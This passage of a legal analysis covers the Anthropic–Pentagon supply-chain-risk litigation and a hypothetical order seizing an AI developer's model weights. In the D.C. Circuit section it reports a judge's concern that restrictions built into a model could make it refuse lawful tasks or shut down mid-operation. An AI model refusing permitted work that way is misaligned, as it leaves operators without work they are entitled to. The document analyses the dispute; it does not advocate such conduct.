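She found first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government therefore had to show that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had kept quiet.

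The government answered that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have been enough reason to blacklist it. The events of February support this more than Lin allowed. Hegseth had tied the blacklisting to the contract and told Anthropic how to avoid it, and the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. Lin relied partly on a later filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been blacklisted even if it had accepted the terms. The filing shows that the government's explanation had shifted, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's speech was the real reason.

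The scope of the punishment is better evidence. A failed negotiation can explain why the military would stop buying Claude, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop, or why a company that sells boots to the army could no longer use Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no statutory authority to extend the ban to contractors' other business.

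On urgency, Lin held that the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, and found no specific reason for the government to skip this step. The department controlled when it would install any future version of Claude, so it had time to raise its concerns with Anthropic.

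In Washington, Anthropic also pointed out that the department was demanding six more months of service from a supplier it called an urgent danger. The government could fairly say that it needed the long transition only because the military had built Claude so deeply into its work, and that removing it overnight would also have caused harm. But if the department could accept the risk for six months, it could probably have waited a few weeks for Anthropic's answer.

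Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" in Section 3252 as covering secret attacks by hostile parties, and she thought a supplier that openly states its terms was doing nearly the opposite. She wrote that even with "maximum deference", she could find no basis for expecting Anthropic to become a saboteur.

She also found that the department had not followed its own procedures. The statute requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The department said a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI assessments.

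The timing further weakened the government's case. Michael's memorandum came one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Since April, officials had been discussing with Anthropic how the government could use the company's Mythos model. Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext.

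She gave the war with Iran no weight when she considered whether a permanent injunction would harm the public. She noted that the government had shown no damage from her earlier injunction, which had been in force for five months. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the D.C. Circuit had left the other designation in place, so the military could keep Claude out of its contracts the whole time. That may be why the government never asked for an emergency stay.

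Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case against Lin's decision. He agrees with her that courts must still review government actions when the government invokes "national security", and that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a serious reason to drop a supplier, which Lin had left the department free to do, but a much weaker reason for the wider bans she struck down.

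### The D.C. Circuit's final ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented.

Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain things, so in Katsas's view the department could reasonably fear that the company would "manipulate" Claude's design to make it fail at tasks the department considered necessary and contractually permitted. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he thought the definition of a supply chain risk depended on what the company does, whatever its reasons. He also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and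 causing operations to fail (Military Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

This makes more sense as the third danger, in which restrictions built into a model lead it to stop working without anyone touching it, than as the remote shutdown that the government had stopped claiming in March. Lin had found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. That finding is compatible with the third danger, because Anthropic's training still affects what a model will do after delivery, when Anthropic no longer controls it.

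Henderson objected to the majority's reading of the statute. She wrote that it does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which must be a slip.)

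The company's best argument is that "manipulate" should mean something underhand because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Otherwise almost any safety feature could count. A speed limiter, for example, prevents uses of a truck that an army might want, but nobody would say the manufacturer had manipulated the truck by fitting one. The government's best answer is that Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate". It could add that a buyer can find a speed limiter by driving the truck, but can't find everything a model might refuse to do, however much they test it.

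The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the panel delayed the effect of its decision. The delay would have made little practical difference, because the designation had applied since March. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November.

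For now, the two rulings allow the department to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defense work, but other agencies may buy it and the same contractors may use it for everything else. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but that the statute before it, the 2018 law, did not require a bad motive. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which means an enemy, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" who "manipulates" one, which could include a supplier with good intentions. On that reading, Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law but not the 2010 law.

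The judges also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban as well as a designation, and those were so much broader than the supposed danger that they looked like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the narrowest part of the government's response, which was also the easiest to defend as an ordinary customer's decision.

But these differences do not explain everything. Henderson had the same statute and evidence as Katsas and Rao and came to the opposite conclusion, so the wording did not force the result. The constitutional claims were also similar in both courts. Lin followed *Hesai* in holding that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, but the court that had decided *Hesai* later rejected Anthropic's due process claim. One possible reason is that the department had reconsidered the Section 4713 designation while the case was pending.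 It sent Anthropic its decision in June, and the court combined a second petition with the first.

The remaining difference seems to be mostly about how much to defer to the government on the facts of the threat. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both said the government deserved deference on national security, but Lin still expected officials to have a specific reason to believe that this supplier would do harm. Katsas and Rao required only a reasonable fear, and they thought Anthropic's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute made the fear reasonable. In an AI race emergency, a judge who followed Lin would ask what evidence the president had of a Chinese breakthrough, while one who followed Katsas might ask only whether it was reasonable to fear one.

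Politics may have played a part. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, also a Republican appointee, would have ruled for the company.

The war alone cannot explain the split. Lin issued her first injunction less than two weeks before the D.C. Circuit refused the stay, apparently during the same conflict. The fighting clearly mattered in April, when the D.C. Circuit was balancing harms and had put the legal questions aside. It seems to have mattered less in September, because a model that might fail in combat would concern any military, even in peacetime.

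### From a blacklist to a takeover

The government's strongest point throughout the litigation was that nobody has a right to sell AI to the Pentagon. Even Lin agreed that the department could choose its own supplier. Under a takeover order, however, the government would be demanding AI that the company was trying to keep. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to impose "an unwanted vendor" on the military would not help the president in that case. He would have to argue instead that judges should not deprive the military of AI it needs, which is closer to Truman's argument about steel.

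The department justified the blacklisting by saying that it could not rely on Anthropic, not by citing China's progress. The technical evidence was therefore about Anthropic's own product, which the company understood better than anyone in the government, so it could refute the claim about remote shutdowns. Anthropic's engineers would know much less about an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory.

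Anthropic lost only one of its main claims before Lin, and it was the one closest to the steel case. The company argued that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin rejected this because the company's few passing references to procurement laws and to Congress's control of spending did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his powers. A company resisting a seizure should do better, since a president has a much stronger claim to direct what federal agencies buy than to take private property. Like the judges in the steel case, Lin blocked the officials carrying out the president's order rather than the president himself.

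No court ruled on whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act, because he never carried out that threat. If a president later tried to take over Anthropic, the company would ask how the government could need models from a supplier it had blacklisted. The government could draw on Katsas's opinion to answer that if the problem is Anthropic deciding what Claude will refuse to do, taking control of the company would solve it.

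## A takeover order with no war, worked through

No judge has had to decide whether a president can make a frontier AI developer hand over its model, so the case below is hypothetical.

On Monday, November 30, 2026, intelligence officials give the president a classified assessment that within six months a Chinese laboratory will probably have an AI system that can do AI research without human researchers. Such a system could help design its own successor, so a small lead might grow quickly. That evening the president declares an emergency. He orders an American developer to give the Department of War a copy of its model weights by midnight on Wednesday, and to turn over most of its computing power to a federal project that will try to automate AI research before the Chinese laboratory does. The company keeps its staff, its customers and its own copy of the weights. It sues on Tuesday morning.

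American and Chinese forces have not fought each other. The conflict with Iran doesn't change that, though a government lawyer would probably mention it.

### Before the deadline

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, expected a company under such an order to comply under protest, because refusing can be a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order. He was writing about the terms on which the military could use Claude. A company can accept new terms on Wednesday and withdraw them on Friday if a judge lets it, but it can't take back its weights, because by Friday officials would have a copy. So the company has less than two days to get a judge to block the handover. If it fails, it can keep the weights from officials only by refusing the order. Its executives would then risk up to a year in prison under the Defense Production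 Act, though the maximum fine is only $10,000.

A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for the same period. The judge would probably treat the president's two demands differently. If she lets him have the computing and later rules that he had no right to it, the company loses some weeks of work, but she can't undo giving him the weights. She could therefore forbid officials to copy the weights, forbid the company to delete them or send them abroad, and let the government use the model on the company's own servers, ahead of other customers. The government would object that its project needs to retrain the model, which it can't do as a customer. That may be true, but the government would struggle to show that the retraining couldn't wait two weeks.

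The company would more likely than not get an order like this from a trial judge, but keeping it in force would be harder. In the steel case, an appeals court suspended the injunction on the day Judge Pine signed it. If an appeals court suspended this order, even for one evening while it read the papers, officials could copy the file and the appeal would hardly matter. The company's lawyers would need to ask in advance that the ban on copying stay in force until the Supreme Court had looked at it.

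### How far AI moves during a lawsuit

The Supreme Court decided the steel case 55 days after Truman seized the mills. Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after it sued, and lost in the D.C. Circuit 200 days after it sued, although the judges had agreed to hurry. Those delays can be compared with estimates of how fast the length of the tasks AI systems can complete is growing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts it at 4.2 months.

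If task length doubles every four months (about 122 days), it grows by a factor of about 3.1 over 200 days (2^(200/122)). If an AI system could do a one-day job when the company sued, its successor might be able to do a three-day job by the time the appeals court ruled. Estimates of the doubling time vary, though. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, the research group that developed the measure, estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

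| Time in court | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days (first Anthropic injunction) | 14% longer tasks | 10% longer | 6% longer |
| 55 days (steel case) | 53% longer | 37% longer | 21% longer |
| 200 days (D.C. Circuit ruling) | 4.7 times as long | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

The measure has serious limits. METR's main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and that success rate is too low for running a laboratory. Most of the tasks involve software, where success is easy to score. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length by the spring of 2026. Most importantly for a judge, the trend describes the best models in general and doesn't show who is ahead. If the American and Chinese laboratories both triple their task length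 during the lawsuit, the gap between them in months stays the same.

The figures are still useful for estimating the effect of delay. During a 14-day restraining order, task length would grow by about 8 percent. A 200-day case would end on June 19, 2027, almost three weeks after the assessment's six-month period ended. Courts can move much faster if they want to, as they did in the Pentagon Papers case.

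### Two harms that nobody can undo

If officials copy the weights and the company then wins, a judge can order them to delete the file, but she can't be sure they did. By June the federal project might also have trained several new models from the original, and she would have to decide whether to order those destroyed too. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built from improperly obtained data. No court appears to have ordered the military to delete such models.

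The company could also lose its researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), a pseudonymous writer who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that a few researchers hold much of the knowledge that keeps a company at the frontier, most of it unwritten. Many of them are rich enough to leave, and California law lets them join a competitor. In jhallard's imagined takeover, work slows first, then three or four important people resign, then investors and customers lose confidence. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment based on one person's experience, but the president would have trouble preventing such resignations. The Defense Production Act lets him put government contracts first, but that power excludes employment contracts, so he couldn't use it to make researchers stay.

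This would help the company with two parts of its case for an injunction. The first is irreparable harm, because no later judgment could bring back a team that has scattered. The second is the public interest. If the takeover slows down one of the best American laboratories, blocking it may serve the public interest even if the president is right about China.

The government would answer that delay is the greater irreversible harm. If the first laboratory to automate AI research can use that automation to improve its next system, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it, and no court could compensate the country for that. The company would still have its own copy of the weights and could keep selling access to the model. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article.

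The government's argument is serious, but its strength depends on how long the judge delays the handover. Suppose she thinks the assessment has an even chance of being right and that, if it is right, the handover has a one in ten chance of deciding the race. (These numbers are invented.) Blocking the handover for good would then carry a 5 percent chance of losing the race, which is a lot if losing would be catastrophic. But a two-week order takes up only two of the government's 26 weeks, so unless the race is extremely close, it adds only a small part of that 5 percent risk. Without an order, the company would lose its secret on the first night. A judge can therefore justify a short order much more easily than a long one, and if she grants an injunction, she should hold the trial within weeks.

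### The president acts alone, or under IEEPA

The company's case is strongest if the president cites no statute. It would probably get the restraining order and the injunction and then win on the merits, because in the steel case the Supreme Court rejected a seizure that also lacked statutory authority, during an actual war. If the company won, the judge would order the secretary of war to stop, return the data centers and delete anything officials had copied.

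The government would rely on Justice Clark's view that a president may act in a grave crisis if Congress has provided no procedure. The company could answer that Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, and that Congress let it expire in 1953, soon after the steel case, according to the budget watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. But letting a power lapse as a war winds down is weaker evidence that Congress opposed it than a vote against it would be. One seizure law from the steel case, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is also still in the U.S. Code. It lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. The government would struggle to name a law in which Congress authorized the purchase of anyone's model weights.

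The computing demand has a different weakness. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 budget. If Congress was still considering that request, or had turned it down, the company would argue that the president had asked Congress to fund computing and then taken the company's instead.

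Under IEEPA, the company would again probably win at each stage. The law covers only property in which foreigners have an interest, so government lawyers might point to the company's foreign investors. That argument is weak, because owning shares in a company doesn't make an investor the owner of its files. The main danger to the company is at the interim stage, where an appeals court could weigh the harms without saying who was likely to win, as the D.C. Circuit did in April.

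### The Defense Production Act

A careful president would use this law instead, because it is the only one of the three that Congress wrote to let presidents give orders to American companies. Its compulsory powers, in Title I, let the president require a company to accept defense orders and put them ahead of its other work. They also let him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The government routinely uses the priority power, including for software. It used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes.

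The rest of the act mostly works with a company's consent. Title III lets the president support production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and the government relied on it to take a stake in the mining company MP Materials. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that a company that formally agrees to such a deal is unlikely to sue over it later, even if it agreed under pressure. Title VII lets officials collect information, and Biden used it to make developers report on how they trained and tested their models. Trump's recent uses have been milder too. In June 2026 he invoked the act to let munitions makers coordinate voluntarily, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. In October he invoked it to offer money for oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense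 Production Act for oil production, refining*.

Most of the act is temporary, and in the hypothetical it is about to expire. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it twice, the second time to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the resulting law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs it extended. So Title I appears to be in force on November 30, with 11 days left. Congress might pass another short extension, since The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) explains that it faces many deadlines on the same day. If the act lapsed, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.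 The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and the power to give companies orders isn't among them.

A bill to renew the act until 2031 would let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's limit would not stop the president in the hypothetical, who has already declared an emergency.

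The computing demand fits Title I fairly well. Data centers are facilities, computing is scarce, and the act protects a company from damages claims by customers whose work it drops to fill a government order. That protection also makes it harder for the company to prove irreparable harm. A judge might well leave this part of the order in force during the lawsuit and then uphold it. But if the order took most of a company's computing indefinitely, the government would come close to running the company.

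A demand for the weights is much harder to fit under the act. Rozenshtein considered two smaller demands on Anthropic. The government might want Claude without the contractual limits on its use, and he thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government in that dispute. Or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions, which looked to him more like demanding a new product. Some agencies believe that the act lets them order products a company doesn't normally make, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. By default, federal regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can remove that protection.

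A handover goes further than either demand. The company sells answers from its model but has never sold the model itself. During the pandemic, officials used the act to redirect vaccines and test kits, but did not take the formulas. The word "allocate" is also awkward for the government, since allocating normally means dividing up something in short supply, and the company would still have the weights after handing over a copy.

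The act's wording gives the government some support. It defines "materials" to include products and technical information related to their use, and "services" to include the development of critical technology. The government would also be in a better position than the FBI was in 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, because Title I at least gives the president an express power to compel companies. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, and a magistrate judge in New York turned it down because Congress had chosen not to give it that power.

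The company would most likely get a restraining order and then an injunction protecting the weights, but lose on some or all of the computing and receive a fair price for what it supplies. It could be less confident about the weights than under IEEPA, because a judge frightened by the assessment could rely on a broadly worded statute. She might also doubt that the major questions doctrine applies to a law whose whole purpose is to let presidents direct industry.

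Hegseth's threat in February shows that the act can also work as a threat. The AP reported that some experts thought using the act as he threatened to would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge. But Baker notes that the possibility of using a power can be enough to get what the government wants. A developer that fears losing its weights might offer priority access and accept federal inspectors without a judge hearing the case.

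### A new act of Congress

If Congress passes a law authorizing the handover, the company will probably lose on everything except compensation. The president would be in Jackson's strongest category, and after the TikTok case a judge would accept a reasonable forecast from Congress about China. She might refuse even a restraining order, because the company could no longer show that it was likely to win. If the law named one company, that company could argue that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. But the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument when TikTok made it.

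Six months is enough time to pass such a law. Biden signed the TikTok law in April 2024, 50 days after its sponsors introduced the first version. But the president would have to move fast or work with his opponents. Democrats will control both chambers by wide margins from January and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Many of them also voted for the TikTok law, so a convincing briefing on China might persuade them. If the briefing failed to persuade them, a judge would have good reason to question how convincing the assessment was.

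### Compensation instead of an injunction

The government could tell the judge that she needn't block the takeover because the company can collect money later, and it has a good precedent for this argument. In 1943 the government took over the Pewee company's coal mine for about five months to head off a strike. It made the managers work as its agents and put up signs calling the mine United States property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the mine and must pay, including $2,241.26 for a loss the mine made under federal control. The justices split five to four over that loss, but none denied that there had been a taking.

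An AI developer would bring such a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't stop a seizure. Model weights would probably qualify as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data a company had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes a trade secret. It also held that courts should not block a legally authorized taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards.

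So compensation can replace an injunction only if a law authorizes the handover. If no law does, the company may not be compensated either. Justice Black noted in the steel case that earlier rulings cast doubt on claims for property that officials had taken unlawfully. A judge therefore has a strong reason to decide whether the handover is authorized before she lets anyone copy the file.

The price would be hard to work out. The usual standard is what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking, but developers don't sell their best weights, and this company would still have its copy. The government would say that the company had lost little if officials kept the weights secret. It could even use the assessment to argue that a model the Chinese were about to overtake wasn't worth much, but by then it would have told another judge that the country could not do without the model.

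The company might also need the money long before it arrived. Pewee waited about eight years from the seizure to the Supreme Court's ruling. Frontier developers owe billions or tens of billions of dollars for computing they have already ordered, according to jhallard, and they rely on new investment to pay for it. If a company can show that it would fail before the Court of Federal Claims ruled, it has a good argument that compensation is not an adequate substitute.

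### If the two navies had exchanged fire

Now suppose that American and Chinese warships had fired on each other in the South China Sea on November 28, killing sailors on both sides, and that everything else stayed the same.

The restraining order would become much harder to get. In April, the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the fighting with Iran when it balanced the harms, and a clash with the country named in the assessment would count for more. A judge might still block the copying for a few days, but she would probably let the government have the computing at once.

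The merits would change less than one might expect, and mostly through the statutes. The president could now argue that he had inherent power to respond to the kind of attack on which Justice Burton had reserved judgment. But Truman lost during a much larger war, even though he could show that the army was firing shells made of steel. This president would have to explain how automating AI research by June would help ships that were in danger in November.

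After an attack or during armed hostilities, IEEPA would also let the president confiscate property outright, but only the property of foreigners who took part. That wouldn't help him take over an American company. The company would point out that Congress had considered confiscation in a conflict and had not authorized it against American owners.

The clash would make a different law the government's best argument. A 1916 provision, now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president order necessary products from any company that can make them, and take possession of the plant if the company refuses. The government must pay fair compensation. A president could hardly say that a laboratory's research progress alone made war imminent, but after the clash he could say that war was imminent, and few judges would contradict him. They would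 still have to decide whether a data center is a plant and whether model weights are a product. In the second Montgomery Ward case, appeals judges stretched "production" to cover a department store, which suggests that some judges would read these terms broadly during a conflict.

With the clash, the president would have a real chance of getting the weights without a new law. Judges would probably also read the Defense Production Act more generously, even though its text would be the same. And Congress would be much more likely to pass a new law within weeks, which would make the other arguments unnecessary.

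### Who could check the assessment?

In every version, the government wants the judge to believe the assessment, but the company can't see the intelligence behind it, and the agencies that collected the intelligence don't build frontier models.

The assessment contains three claims, and secrecy mostly protects only the first, which concerns what the laboratory has, such as its chips, staff and latest test results. The second is that a laboratory with those things could automate AI research in six months. The third is that an American project with this company's weights could do it sooner. The company's engineers could respond to the second claim from an unclassified summary, and to the third without any secret information. They might say, for example, that the federal project would need months to learn how to train the model, or that the researchers it depended on would quit.

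The judge could also compare the assessment with outside estimates. In early 2026, jhallard put the American lead at about seven months. That figure could be wrong, but if the government believes a Chinese laboratory has since caught up, it should be able to say roughly how. Stolen weights or a new training method would be plausible explanations.

The company wants to keep its weights, so it is not a neutral witness, and its rivals might want it to lose them. The government could also quote developers' own forecasts, since Anthropic has written publicly about AI systems that help to build their successors. The federal experts who test models at the Commerce Department work for the president who signed the order. A judge would do better to appoint her own expert, perhaps a retired researcher with a clearance and no shares in any developer, and give that person a week with the classified record.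 Judge Warren decided against using experts in 1979, but this judge would need to know only whether the handover would make enough difference in six months to justify doing it before she has ruled.
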